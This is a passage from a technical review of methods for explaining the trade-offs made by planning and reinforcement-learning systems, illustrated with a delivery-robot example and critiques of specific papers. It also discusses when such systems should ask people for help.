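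The 2026 scale is stricter about explanation than the 2017 requirement, which Tomforde, the third author of the review, also co-wrote. The 2017 requirement was that a system reason about its decisions "on request", but the scale rates a system that explains itself only on request as at best ready for self-explanation. A delivery robot that answered every question about its routes fully and faithfully, but only when asked, would meet the explanation half of the 2017 requirement and remain at level 1 of the scale.

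The stricter standard has some merit, because the people in the corridor may never learn that there was a decision to ask about. But it ranks systems by whether they explain themselves unprompted before it considers how good their explanations are. The model car gets a higher level for volunteering a cause from a fixed list than the "why did you do that?" button could get for reconstructing a chain of reasons, because someone has to press the button. A user who is supposed to keep ultimate control surely benefits more from a good answer to her own question than from an unrequested label. The 2017 wording seems the better minimum, with unprompted explanation as a useful addition.

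The definition and the levels also do not cover asking people for help. A system could reach level 5 and explain every trade-off it had made without asking a person which trade-off she wanted. Among the methods in this section, MAB-EX may consult an expert about behaviour it cannot explain, and Langley and colleagues let an agent ask what an ambiguous question means. In both cases the system asks for help with its explanation, after it has chosen what to do.

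## Explaining a plan by the alternatives it rejected

Someone who asks why a robot took route B usually has another route in mind. A contrastive explanation compares the chosen route with an alternative. A trace of the robot's activity contains that alternative only if the robot recorded it at the time. But a robot that plans with a model of its task can reuse the model to work out what it would have done if one objective had mattered more.

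*Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2020) presents a method for explaining a plan by comparing it with rejected alternatives. Its example is a robot crossing a building with three objectives: a short trip, few collisions and little intrusion into areas where people work.

### The planning model

The robot plans with a Markov decision process (MDP), a model for decisions whose results depend partly on chance. An MDP specifies the states the robot can be in, the actions it can take in each state, the probability that an action leads to each possible next state, and the cost of each action. Here, a state is a location together with a speed setting, and the actions are driving to a neighbouring location and switching between full and half speed. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier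 ones. The planner looks for the policy with the lowest expected total cost from start to goal.

Wohlrab's *Software-Enabled Solutions for Human-on-the-Loop Autonomous Systems* shows a few lines of such a model. In one, a move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the robot where it was, so the robot needs 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 attempts on average. If each attempt took two minutes, the expected time for the move would be 2.5 minutes. The minutes and headcounts in the delivery robot's route table can be expected values of this kind, which makes each route a policy.

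An MDP needs only one cost for each action. That is enough to choose a plan, but an explanation needs the separate objectives. Sukkerd and colleagues therefore have the designer write a function QAᵢ(s, a) for each objective i, which gives the amount that action a in state s adds to it. (QA stands for "quality attribute", their term for an objective.) The planner minimises the weighted sum

C(s, a) = k₁ QA₁(s, a) + k₂ QA₂(s, a) + …

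where every k is positive. For the delivery robot, the two values of k are w and 1 − w.

The designer also has to specify what each function depends on. In the example, every location has a label (public, semi-private or private), and every move has a distance and a density of obstacles. Intrusiveness depends on the label, travel time depends on the distance, and collisions depend on the density of obstacles. The designer supplies everyday names for the objectives too, so the program can use them in sentences.

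Once the planner has a policy π, the program can calculate the expected total for each objective separately:

Jᵢ(s) = QAᵢ(s, π(s)) + Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) Jᵢ(s′)

The total expected from state s is what the next action adds, plus the average of the totals expected from the states it may lead to. How the program reports a total depends on the kind of objective:

| Kind of objective | Example | What the explanation reports |
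|---|---|---|
| Count of events | Collisions | An expected number, such as 0.8 collisions |
| Standard measurement | Travel time | An amount with its unit, such as 10 minutes |
| Graded severity | Intrusiveness | How often each grade occurs, such as "somewhat intrusive" at two locations |

Graded severity needs different treatment because it has no natural unit. If a designer gives a somewhat intrusive location 1 penalty point and a very intrusive one 3, a total of 3 could mean three mild intrusions or one serious one, and a user couldn't tell which. Sukkerd and colleagues report the number of locations at each grade instead.

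This is clearer, but it doesn't tell the user that the planner still used the penalties, and so treated one serious intrusion as equal to three mild ones. Similarly, the delivery robot counts someone who steps aside and someone who stops work as one disturbance each. A person may disagree with that even if she accepts how many minutes the robot treats as equal to one disturbance.

### Searching for an alternative

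For each objective, the program looks for an alternative plan that improves it. It sets a limit θᵢ, which is the chosen plan's value for that objective minus a required improvement δᵢ. It then reduces the objective's weight to a small number and solves the planning problem again under the limit. Since the limit already guarantees the improvement, the planner can minimize the loss on the other objectives. The small remaining weight breaks ties between plans that are otherwise equal.

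Suppose the delivery robot has w = 0.5 and has chosen route B, which takes ten minutes. If the program requires a saving of at least three minutes, an alternative must take at most seven minutes, and only route A does. No route disturbs fewer people than B, which disturbs three, so for disturbances the explanation is just that B is already the best.

Sukkerd and colleagues put the result into a fixed sentence pattern. The delivery robot's explanation would be, "I could save 4 minutes by taking route A instead. However, this would disturb 6 more people. I decided not to do that because the time saved is not worth the extra disturbance."

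The program could check all four routes in the example, but a building with many locations has far too many policies to check one by one. Sukkerd and colleagues therefore use a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. Each main unknown, x(s, a), is the expected number of times the robot takes action a in state s. For the unreliable move above, x would be 1.25. The expected cost of the plan is the sum of each x multiplied by the cost of its action.

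The constraints make sure that these numbers describe a possible trip. The robot must leave every intermediate state as often as it enters it, leave the start once more than it returns there, and reach the goal once. It may use only one action in each state, and the total for the objective under study must stay within the limit. With C′ for the cost after the change of weight, the program is:

minimise Σ x(s, a) C′(s, a), subject to

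- out(s) = in(s) for intermediate states, out(s₀) = in(s₀) + 1 for the start, and a total flow of 1 into the goal
- x(s, a) ≤ X Δ(s, a), where each Δ(s, a) is 0 or 1 and at most one of them is 1 in each state
- Σ x(s, a) QAᵢ(s, a) ≤ θᵢ

Here X is a constant at least as large as any x. Sukkerd and colleagues also give a version for systems that run indefinitely and minimise their average cost, which would suit a traffic-light controller.

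The whole-number unknowns Δ rule out plans in which the robot chooses at random. Without them, the best plan under an eight-minute limit would be to toss a coin between routes A and B, which averages eight minutes and six disturbances, while route C takes eight minutes and disturbs seven people. But the robot makes this trip only once, and telling a user that it could have tossed a coin does little to explain why it did not take another route. Sukkerd and colleagues exclude such plans for similar reasons.

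### How much improvement to ask for

The required improvement affects which alternative the user hears about. If the required saving is only one minute, routes A and C both qualify. The program then picks C because it disturbs fewer people, and explains that the robot could have saved two minutes by disturbing four more people.

This is true, but it can mislead. Suppose the user thinks saving a minute is worth 1.7 disturbances. Two minutes are then worth 3.4 disturbances to her, which is less than four, so she agrees that B is better than C and approves the plan. But A would save four minutes, worth 6.8 disturbances to her, and disturb only six more people. She should have preferred A, which the explanation did not mention.

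Sukkerd and colleagues give a different reason for avoiding small improvements. The alternative may be too similar to the chosen plan to show the trade-off. They suggest targeting a larger improvement and letting the planner miss the target at a penalty. An alternative that misses it should still improve on the original plan.

The penalty also needs care. Suppose the target is seven minutes and the penalty is p for each minute over it. If we ignore the small weight left on time, the total the planner minimizes is 4.5 for A, 3.5 + p for C and 1.5 + 3p for B. When p is above 1, the planner picks A. When p is below 1, it returns B, the plan it was supposed to find an alternative to, because the constraint as Sukkerd and colleagues write it also admits plans only as good as the original. They say that choosing the target and the penalty can be challenging and leave it to work on specific applications.

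### What "not worth it" explains

When the robot says the time is "not worth it", it only restates the weight, since w = 0.5 makes four minutes count for less than six disturbances. If the user asks why, the robot can only repeat that its weights make it so, because nothing in the method justifies them.

Sukkerd and colleagues have a narrower aim: to let users judge whether the robot's decisions fit their own goals and preferences. I think the sentence serves that aim. Someone who would gladly disturb six people to save four minutes now knows that the robot's trade-off between time and disturbance differs from hers. To find out why, she needs to ask whoever set the robot's weights.

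She also can't determine the weight from this explanation, because a robot with w = 0.1 would choose B too and give exactly the same one. But if an alternative saved four minutes and disturbed just one more person, only the robot with w = 0.5 would take it.

It would therefore help to add when the decision would change. The robot would take route A if a minute counted for more than one and a half disturbances (w above 0.6). Garlan's 2021 talk, *Model-Based Explanation for Automated Decision Making*, included what would happen if priorities changed as one of the questions an explanation should answer, but the sentence pattern leaves it out.

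The program has to compare B with the right alternative to find this switching point. Comparing B with A gives the correct value, 0.6, while comparing B with C gives 0.67, by which point the robot would already have switched to A. In general, comparing two plans gives only an upper limit on the switching point, because the robot may switch to a third plan at a lower weight.

The words "I decided not to do that" can also mislead, because the program finds route A after the planner has made its choice, and the planner may never have considered A individually. The sentence is still fair if the planner found an optimal plan, since no other plan is then better. But if an organic system settles for a good enough plan, the search for an explanation might turn up a better plan, and the honest answer would be that the robot had missed it.

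### Letting the user name the alternative

In the explanations described so far, the program chooses the alternative, but the user may want to know about a different one. Garlan describes work in progress on turning the user's question into a constraint. If the user asks why the robot did not wait for someone to move an obstacle, the planner solves the problem again with waiting as a requirement, and the program compares the two plans. The user can then refine the question and ask again. If no plan can do everything the user asks, the planner looks for one that does as much of it as possible.

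*RADAR-X* (2020) describes an interface that also handles impossible requests. The user lists actions she expected in the plan. The program tests subsets of her list, starting with the empty set, to find which actions cannot go together. It can also show her the largest subsets that fit into a valid plan, so she can choose one.

### Goals that cannot go together

The methods of Sukkerd and colleagues need weights, which the user may be unable to give. Eifler and Hoffmann (2020), in *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations*, assume that her preferences are hard to find out and may not fit any formula. They describe a tool in which she picks some goals, sees a plan that achieves them, asks why it does not achieve others, and changes her selection. Each goal is a property that a plan either has or lacks, such as delivering a certain package or avoiding a certain road.

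The explanations rely on minimal unsolvable goal subsets, which I will call conflicts. No plan can achieve every goal in a conflict, but dropping any one goal makes the rest achievable together. If the user asks about a goal in a conflict, and the current plan achieves all the other goals in it, she would have to give up at least one of them to get the goal she asked about.

Suppose the delivery robot has three goals: to arrive within eight minutes, disturb at most five people and pass the mail room. Suppose also that only routes C and D pass the mail room.

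| Route | Within 8 minutes | At most 5 people | Passes the mail room |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | No |
| B | No | Yes | No |
| C | Yes | No | Yes |
| D | No | Yes | Yes |

No route is both fast and quiet, so those two goals conflict. Each is compatible with the mail room, as routes C and D show. No route meets all three goals either, but that set is not minimal, because speed and quiet still conflict without the mail room.

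The robot has taken route B. If the user asks why it will not arrive within eight minutes, the answer is that arriving that soon would mean disturbing more than five people. If she asks why it does not pass the mail room, the answer is that it could, without giving up any goal that route B achieves. The planner had no reason to prefer a route past the mail room because nobody had required one.

That second answer also shows that the method ignores differences that do not cross a goal's threshold. Switching from B to D would take another minute and disturb two more people, but neither difference changes which goals are met, because B was already over the time limit and D still meets the limit of five people. Goals like these avoid the need for weights, but someone has to choose the thresholds.

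Eifler and Hoffmann use a larger example, in which two trucks, each with three units of fuel, have to deliver packages. The example has eleven desired properties and ten conflicts. One conflict is obvious, since a package cannot end up at both the post office and the packing station. Others come from the shortage of fuel and are much harder to see. For example, the red truck can't avoid the road between the café and the packing station if the same truck has to carry packages 0 and 2. A user would be unlikely to discover this from one plan alone.

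### Asking in ordinary language

*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach and added a language-model interface. Besides conflicts, it uses corrections, which are minimal sets of goals whose removal makes the remaining goals achievable. A correction must include at least one goal from every conflict. In the example above, the two possible corrections are dropping the limit on time and dropping the limit on disturbances.

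They collected question types by interviewing future users of a planning system at a manufacturing company. When no plan can achieve the required goals, users can ask why, or what to change. When there is a plan, they can ask why it misses a goal, what would happen if they insisted on that goal, whether the goal is possible, and how to achieve it. When human planners gave sample answers about whether a goal was possible, they never considered giving up one they had already achieved, so the program answers no if the new goal would require this. If the user then asks how to achieve the goal, the program lists which goals she could give up.

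In one of their examples, a parent has time either to cook dinner or to take the children to a match, and the current plan includes the match. If the parent asks how to find time to cook, a language model translates the question into a formal request for a way to achieve the cooking goal. A conventional program looks up the corrections and returns the match as the goal to drop, and a language model puts this into a sentence. Other parts of the interface suggest questions and can turn a new wish into a formal goal.

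Fouilhé and colleagues don't use the language model for the planning itself because they think such models can't do complex planning reliably. This reason may not last, since one of the works they cite for it is a 2025 paper by Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp called *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. A better reason for the same design is that a program that searches the possibilities exhaustively can prove that two goals conflict, meaning that *no* plan achieves both. A language model's failure to find such a plan doesn't prove that none exists.

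That guarantee does not cover the final sentence. The researchers checked 100 questions, and the language model, GPT-4.1 mini, correctly identified both the type of question and the goals in 91 of them. In some of the errors, the model treated a question as a follow-up and answered it without consulting the conflict program. The researchers did not measure whether the final summaries were correct, and a summary that left out the one conflict the user cared about would read as smoothly as a complete one. This matters more when there is a lot to summarise, and their main test problem had 19 goals with 224 conflicts and 313 corrections.

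### Explaining many alternatives at once

People who set a robot's weights need to know how its behaviour changes across the whole range of weights. In *Explaining quality attribute tradeoffs in automated planning for self-adaptive systems*, Wohlrab, Cámara and colleagues (2023) address this by running the planner many times with different weights and looking for patterns in the resulting plans.

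Their main example is a robot on a 69-location map, with travel time, collisions and intrusiveness as its objectives. They collected 215 plans, first used statistical methods to find the directions in which the plans differ most, and found that the weight on intrusiveness mattered more than the other two weights. They then grouped similar plans into four clusters, which they named by hand: fast, balanced, collision-avoidant and intrusiveness-avoidant. Someone choosing the weights can start by comparing these four kinds of behaviour instead of reading all 215 plans.

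Finally, they trained a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests, to predict what the robot does at an important location. If intrusiveness has a high weight and collisions a low one, the robot generally moves on to a public location. If travel time has a high weight and intrusiveness a low one, it avoids the important location. For weights in between, it goes on to a private location.

The thresholds can be close together. In their second example, a fleet of drones searches for targets while trying not to be shot down. At one point in the mission, the drones descend two levels if the weight on avoiding destruction is below 0.82, stay at the same altitude if it is between 0.82 and 0.91, and climb if it is above 0.91.

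For the delivery robot, the same procedure would find that the optimal route switches from B to A near w = 0.6. It would never find route C, because C is not optimal at any weight. The constrained search of Sukkerd and colleagues can find C, so the two methods explore different sets of alternatives even if they use the same planner.

Wohlrab and colleagues intend their method for training the people who set the weights and do not expect it to run continuously alongside the robot. They acknowledge that reading the plots takes expertise. Nilsson built a more accessible tool for a master's thesis that Wohlrab supervised, *A quality-focused explainability approach for robot mission planning* (2023). Users set the weights, see the resulting route on a map and read a comparison with other routes. *Focusing on What Matters*, by Cámara, Wohlrab and colleagues, reports using the statistical part of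 the approach in software architecture and smart manufacturing as well as for service robots.

### Time, numbers and the model

Every new comparison may require solving another planning problem, and the constrained version can be much harder than the original because some of its unknowns must be whole numbers. Wohlrab and colleagues needed about 43 seconds on an ordinary laptop to generate their robot plans and another 20 to analyse them. That is fine for training but slow for someone waiting in a corridor for an answer. Fouilhé and colleagues calculated all the conflicts in advance for their test, which made the answers fast but prevented users from adding their own goals.

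Plans become harder to explain as the number of objectives grows. Sukkerd and colleagues keep the explanation short by looking for at most one alternative per objective, but the explanation may then omit a plan that is slightly worse on one objective and better on several others. Trying every combination of weights in steps of 0.1 takes 11 runs for two objectives, 66 for three and 1,001 for five. Wohlrab and colleagues tested at most three objectives, and for larger problems they suggest sampling coarsely first and then more finely near the thresholds. With yes-or-no goals, the number of subsets doubles with each new goal and passes half a million at 19, although a program can skip any set that contains a known conflict.

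The explanations also depend on the model being right. If the robot's headcount for a corridor is wrong, solving the problem again with the same model will not reveal the mistake. The explanation cannot mention anything the designer left out of the model, such as the noise the robot makes outside a lecture room. Some systems have no such model to solve again, because they learned what to do by trial and error.

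## Explaining decisions learned by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and gradually changes its behaviour to increase the total reward. This suits self-adaptive systems, because their designers often don't know in advance what effect an action will have. *Explaining Online Reinforcement Learning Decisions of Self-Adaptive Systems* (Feit, Metzger and Pohl, 2022) cites a survey which found that since 2019 such systems have used learning more often than fixed rules.

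Suppose the delivery robot had learned its routes this way instead of planning them. Its reward for a trip is the cost with a minus sign, so with w = 0.5 it gets −7.5 for taking route A. For every state s and action a, the robot keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward it can expect if it takes a now and its best-rated action at every later step. After each step it corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α (r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

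Here r is the reward the robot has just received, s′ is the state it has reached, and the maximum is its highest estimate for any action available there. The number α determines how far one experience moves the estimate, and γ determines how much later rewards count. If later rewards count in full, the robot's estimates in the lobby will approach −7.5 for route A, −6.5 for B, −7.5 for C and −8.0 for D. It takes B because that estimate is the highest.

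The robot never made a plan, and it has no model of the building to predict what would have happened on another route. It can't report minutes or headcounts either, because it learned from a reward that had already added them together. If the person waiting asks why it didn't take A, it can only reply that B's estimate is 1.0 higher.

In larger systems, a neural network replaces the table of estimates and computes each estimate using thousands of parameters. Feit and colleagues consider it practically impossible for a person to relate those parameters to particular decisions.

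*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and sorts them by whether they explain a whole policy, a sequence of events or a single action. When objectives compete, it also matters whether an explanation reveals the trade-off between them, and a method can explain an action without doing so.

### One estimate per objective

Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, keep the objectives apart during learning. The program receives a separate reward for each objective and learns a separate estimate from it. It still chooses the action with the highest total, but it can now compare two actions objective by objective. For the delivery robot with w = 0.5, the estimates would be:

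| | Time | Disturbance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | −3.0 | −4.5 | −7.5 |
| Route B | −5.0 | −1.5 | −6.5 |
| B minus A | −2.0 | +3.0 | +1.0 |

The last row is what Juozapaitis and colleagues call a reward difference explanation. Route B is worse by 2.0 on time and better by 3.0 on disturbance.

This row gets long when there are many objectives, so they also define a shorter version, which gives the smallest set of advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages. Suppose a robot tracks four objectives, and its chosen route is better than the alternative by 5 on disturbance, 2 on noise and 1 on battery use, but worse by 4 on time. The advantage on disturbance is enough to outweigh the disadvantage on time, so the short explanation mentions only those two. If the route were worse by 6 on time, the robot would have to mention noise as well, since 5 is less than 6 but 5 + 2 is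 more.

A second set contains the disadvantages that show why every listed advantage is needed. To find it, the program leaves out the smallest listed advantage and looks for the fewest disadvantages that outweigh the other listed advantages. In the case with a disadvantage of 6, the listed advantages total only 5 without noise, so the lost time outweighs them.

The short explanation is quicker to read but can leave out something a user needs. Someone who doesn't care about disturbance would want to know whether the route is still better without that advantage. It isn't, because 2 + 1 is less than 4. If the smaller advantages had been 3 and 2, the route would still have been better, but the short explanation would have been the same.

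The method also depends on how the program learns its separate estimates. If each one is trained independently, the estimates are based on different future actions. Suppose the robot is in a side room and considers going to the lobby. Its time estimate would be based on taking route A afterwards, and its disturbance estimate on taking route B. Together they would describe a six-minute trip that disturbs three people, but no such route exists.

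Juozapaitis and colleagues found this fault in a small grid world with gold, treasure, cliffs and a monster. One program stayed directly below the treasure, repeatedly trying to move right into a wall. Moving up would have won the treasure but ended the game. The program's estimate for gold was based on fetching the gold later, and its estimate for treasure was based on fetching the treasure later, so waiting seemed to offer both.

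They correct this by updating every estimate assuming that the program will next take the action with the highest *total*. They prove that, with a table of estimates and under the usual conditions for this kind of learning, each estimate converges to the correct value for the best overall policy. The proof does not cover neural networks, but their networks came very close to the correct values in the grid world.

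The second test was a simulated moon landing, where a crash loses 100 points and a safe landing earns 100. The simulation's designers had added smaller "shaping" rewards as hints, such as points for slowing down or getting closer to the landing pad. The separate estimates showed that the hints about speed and distance determined the lander's choices almost entirely, even near the pad, where one would expect the danger of crashing to matter most. The total alone would have given a designer no reason to suspect this.

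Reward decomposition explains a single action. The explanation is faithful because it reports the same estimates the program uses to choose the action, but those estimates can still be wrong. If the robot learned about corridor A during exam week, it will accurately report an expectation that is out of date.

The method reveals only part of the trade-off, because each estimate combines an expected amount with its weight. The −2.0 for time could mean four minutes at a weight of 0.5 or twenty minutes at a weight of 0.1. A user who finds the figure too large can't tell whether to correct the expected time or the weight. The robot could easily avoid this by learning the estimates in minutes and numbers of people, and applying the weights only when it chooses an action. It could then report the amounts and the weights separately.

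### Picking the moments to explain

A system that adapts every few seconds makes far more decisions than people want to read about. XRL-DINE, a technique by Feit and colleagues, therefore combines reward decomposition with a filter. It trains one network for each objective and shows developers a dashboard with three kinds of information.

The first kind marks decisions that went against one of the objectives. The program checks whether an objective's own estimates differ strongly between actions, and whether that objective alone would have led to a different action. If both are true, it reports the decision and that other action. The second kind marks peaks, where every available action leads to a state with a lower estimate, and troughs, where every action leads to a state with a higher one. The third shows how much each objective contributes to the rating of each action.

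Unlike an anomaly detector, XRL-DINE could report the delivery robot's choice of route B even though it is routine, because route A would be better if only time mattered. It reports the choice only if the estimates differ strongly enough to meet a threshold that developers set. In a test over 62,000 time steps, changing that threshold changed the share of decisions reported from nearly none to all.

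Feit and colleagues tried the technique on a simulated web application. The program can add or remove servers and change how many visitors receive optional content, such as recommendations. This content earns money but takes computing power. The program's reward is 4 × user satisfaction + 2 × revenue + 1 × costs. The costs term is negative, and user satisfaction depends on how fast the pages load.

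In their example, the number of requests rises. The program stops sending optional content and cuts the servers from ten to eight, giving up revenue to keep users satisfied and lower costs. For much of this period, revenue alone would have favoured adding servers. At one point the program chooses to change nothing, and adding a server is a close second. The dashboard shows that user satisfaction contributed most to that choice, but the choice also depended on the small contribution from costs, the objective with the lowest weight. A developer who thinks the choice was a mistake can see which weights to reconsider.

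This comes close to explaining a trade-off, at least for someone who can read the dashboard and knows the weights. But Feit and colleagues chose those weights partly so that no objective would completely dominate the others, which gave the technique real trade-offs to display. They also warn that delays can make the results hard to interpret. A new server takes time to start, while removing optional content helps at once, so the program may choose to remove content because it works sooner.

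Their first evaluation counted explanations but did not test whether anyone understood them. Metzger, Laufer and colleagues later gave the tool to 54 software engineers in *A User Study on Explainable Online Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Systems* (2023).

XRL-DINE also needs estimates for individual actions, but some learning methods adjust the policy directly and never produce them. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* partly addresses this problem by adding separate estimates to actor-critic methods, which train a policy and an estimate of its value together.

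### What would have had to be different

Counterfactual explanations need not use the program's internal estimates. The explaining program starts from a state in which the policy chose one action and looks for a similar state in which the policy would have chosen another. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) presents EARL, a software library with four methods for producing such explanations.

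One method takes records of the policy's behaviour and sorts the states by the action the policy took. It then trains a neural network, the generator, to turn a state from one group into a similar state from another. A second network learns to distinguish the generated states from real ones, which trains the generator to produce realistic states.

The other three search through states that the system could reach. They favor states that are only a few actions away, likely to be reached under the policy, and not very dependent on luck. The original version explores a tree of possible actions from the present state. A faster version uses an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies and selects candidate sequences of actions. The last version goes back a few steps and searches for a different course of events from there. For the delivery robot, it might find that if the robot had set off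 five minutes earlier, before a lecture ended, the robot would have met six people in corridor A instead of nine and taken that route.

Gajcin and colleagues tested the methods on a simulation modelled on New York's bike-sharing system. The simulation has five stations, two of which often run short of bikes. The policy uses 38 features, such as the weather and the number of bikes at each station, to choose how many bikes to move and between which stations. From the 306 states that occurred, the researchers picked the 100 where the best and worst actions differed most. Each method found a counterfactual for 99% of these states.

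| Method | Time per explanation | Plausible results | Features changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained generator | Under a millisecond | 82% | 69% |
| Tree search | 191 seconds | 100% | 31% |
| Evolutionary search, forwards | 35 seconds | 100% | 57% |
| Evolutionary search, backwards | 71 seconds | 100% | 59% |

The generator is fast only after more than half a day of training. A state counted as plausible if it obeyed three capacity rules, for instance that a station cannot hold more bikes than it has room for. The search methods always met this standard because they only visit states that the simulator can produce. They therefore need a simulator they can reset to any earlier moment. A bike company may have one, but a robot that learned in a real building cannot return the people there to their earlier positions.

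The number of changed features seems a more serious problem than the waiting time. Even the tree search changed about 12 of the 38 features on average, and the generator changed about 26. When an explanation lists a dozen changes, a user can hardly tell which of them mattered. The test also accepted any change of action, so as Gajcin and colleagues describe it, a state in which the policy moves nine bikes instead of ten between the same two stations would count. They did not test the explanations on users.

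These explanations concern single actions, and they can leave the trade-off hidden. The bike policy has two objectives, avoiding shortages and moving few bikes:

reward = −100 × missing bikes − 0.01 × bikes moved

Preventing one shortage is therefore worth moving 10,000 bikes. Since the policy can move at most ten at a time, the cost of moving them hardly ever matters. Whoever pays for the vans might object strongly, but an explanation could easily hide the problem. Saying that the policy would have left the bikes alone if the busy station had had five more sounds sensible, but it could be equally true of a policy that counted a missing bike as worth moving only a hundred others. Separate estimates for the two objectives would have made the imbalance obvious.

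A counterfactual about the state can sometimes reveal a weight indirectly. With w = 0.5, the delivery robot would take route A if doing so disturbed at most six people. With w = 0.3, the limit would be four. Someone who knew all the times and headcounts could work backwards from that limit to the rate of exchange, but only if she also knew that the robot had reported the smallest sufficient change and that nothing else was different. This is not possible with EARL's results, which involve a dozen or more changes at once.

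A counterfactual about the weight would answer her question directly, but it is harder to find for a learned policy than for a program that plans. A learned policy is usually trained with one set of weights, so finding out how it would behave with others requires retraining it.

### Which habits serve which objective

Some learned policies avoid this by taking the weights as an input. If the delivery robot had such a policy, an engineer could enter 0.7 instead of 0.5 and watch it take route A. The engineer would see that the behaviour changes, but in a more complicated task might not be able to tell which part of the new behaviour saves the time.

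*TREX* (Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) tries to answer that question for three simulated robots. For each of three settings of the weights, it runs a trained policy for 25 episodes and cuts the recordings into overlapping stretches of 20 steps. A neural network turns each stretch into a list of numbers, and a standard clustering program groups similar lists. The groups should correspond to habits, such as long leaps or short hops.

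They then train one new policy to imitate all the recordings, and one more for each group, leaving that group out. If the policy trained without a group is faster but uses more energy, the habit in that group presumably saved energy but made the policy slower. The idea of leaving out recordings comes from a 2023 method by Deshmukh and colleagues for policies with a single objective.

The clearest results come from HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, with speed and energy saving weighted equally. Higher numbers are better for both objectives.

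| Imitation policy | Speed | Energy saving |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on everything | 1,781 | 2,129 |
| Without group 0 | 2,387 (+34%) | 1,813 (−15%) |
| Without group 1 | 2,206 (+24%) | 2,004 (−6%) |
| Without group 2 | 1,273 (−29%) | 2,360 (+11%) |

The recordings fit these numbers. In group 0 the robot takes small, slow hops, and in group 2 it takes long, fast strides. (The paper's discussion section states the opposite effect of removing group 0, but its table and earlier description agree.) When speed had three times the weight of energy saving, removing any one group changed neither objective by more than 5%, so the method found no habit that mattered much.

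Rajapakse and colleagues condense the two changes into a score, which is supposed to be high when one objective gains and the other loses. Their formula appears to contain a misprint:

score = |w₁ΔR₁ − w₂ΔR₁|

Here ΔR₁ is the relative change in the first objective. As printed, the score does not depend on the second objective and is always zero when the weights are equal, yet the paper's tables report equal-weight scores of up to 0.488. Replacing the second ΔR₁ with ΔR₂ gives a formula that matches the scores for the swimming robot and most of those for Ant, a four-legged robot. The HalfCheetah scores match |ΔR₁ − ΔR₂| without weights, so when the weights are equal they are twice as large as the corrected formula would give. Scores therefore shouldn't be compared between robots, and the separate changes in the two objectives are more informative anyway.

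Even the corrected score does not always single out trade-offs. Ant's two objectives are the distances it covers in two directions. Its highest score, 0.418, was for a group whose removal reduced one distance by 61% and the other by 15%. The score is high because the losses were unequal, but both objectives got worse, so the robot seems to have lost a useful skill.

A bigger worry is that TREX explains the imitation policies and not the original one. Rajapakse and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the behavioural shifts as minor, but they were large for the swimming robot. With most of the weight on energy saving, the imitation trained on all the data scored 36% higher on the first objective than the policy it copied, while removing a group changed that objective by 28% at most. This gap makes it hard to know how much of the effect came from removing the group. The tables also give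 only one figure per policy, with no range over repeated training runs. The HalfCheetah results at equal weights look more reliable, since the imitation was about 10% slower than the original and removing a group changed its speed by at least 24%.

Training a new policy for every group also takes a lot of computation, and removing groups one at a time can miss behaviours that can replace each other. If the robot has two ways of saving energy, losing just one may have little effect. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Using Routed Ensembles and Trajectory Attribution* (Zhang, Xiong and Zhang, 2026) estimates how recorded stretches influence learning in a way that can capture such interactions. The paper uses these estimates to reduce conflict between objectives during training, but they might also help explain decisions.

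TREX can show how a policy achieves its trade-off, which the other methods do not attempt, but it can't explain why the delivery robot took route B at 10:40. People may also find its results hard to use, since Feng and colleagues' *Reproducibility Study of "Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories"* confirmed that the 2023 method works but found its explanations harder to interpret in more complex environments.

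### Explaining the choice between policies

Someone has to choose a policy before anyone can ask about its decisions. A learning program can produce a set of Pareto-optimal policies, each balancing the objectives differently, but the person choosing may see only a long table of average results.

These averages can hide differences that most people would care about. Suppose two policies for the delivery robot both take ten minutes and disturb three people per trip on average. One disturbs three people every time, while the other disturbs nobody on nine trips and thirty people on the tenth, when it drives through the canteen at lunchtime.

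Osika, Zatarain-Salazar and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Trade-offs*, therefore group policies by both their results and their behaviour. To describe behaviour, they run each policy fifty times and pick out the five states where its choice of action matters most, measured by the gap between its highest and lowest estimates. An evolutionary algorithm then searches for ways to group policies with similar results and behaviour. It returns several groupings, some better at separating results and others at separating behaviour. The person choosing a policy could then compare a few groups, each shown with its average results and a short video of a typical policy.

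The main example has twelve policies for driving on a motorway, with the objectives of going fast, avoiding collisions and keeping to the right. All twelve avoided collisions well, so the choice was between speed and keeping right. Grouping the policies by results alone and by behaviour alone gave two groupings that agreed little more than expected by chance. For instance, three fast policies had similar results, but the videos showed that two of them overtook flexibly while the third always stayed far behind the car in front.

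Osika and colleagues' algorithm clearly beat a standard clustering method in one of four environments (2.45 against 1.75) on a measure of how well the groupings cover both criteria. It was slightly better in the motorway example, and there was almost no difference in the other two. They did not test whether the groups help people choose.

Their description of behaviour is also limited, because it records the five important states but not what the policy did in them. The algorithm could not distinguish two policies that acted differently in each of the same five states, though the videos would show the difference.

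The set of policies may also be incomplete. Osika and colleagues trained their program with 1,000 combinations of weights and kept the policies that no other policy beat. Like planning with many different weights, this method would miss a compromise such as route C, however well the program grouped the policies it kept.

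## How a system decides when to ask a person

A system explains a trade-off after making it. The 2017 requirement also says that a system must ask for help, which it usually has to do before it acts if the answer is to make a difference.

The delivery robot might need a person for three reasons. It has no arms, so somebody has to press the lift button. It may lack a fact, such as whether the people who work along corridor A are away at a meeting. Or it may have complete information about the routes but not about which trade-off people want, because nobody has given it the weight w.

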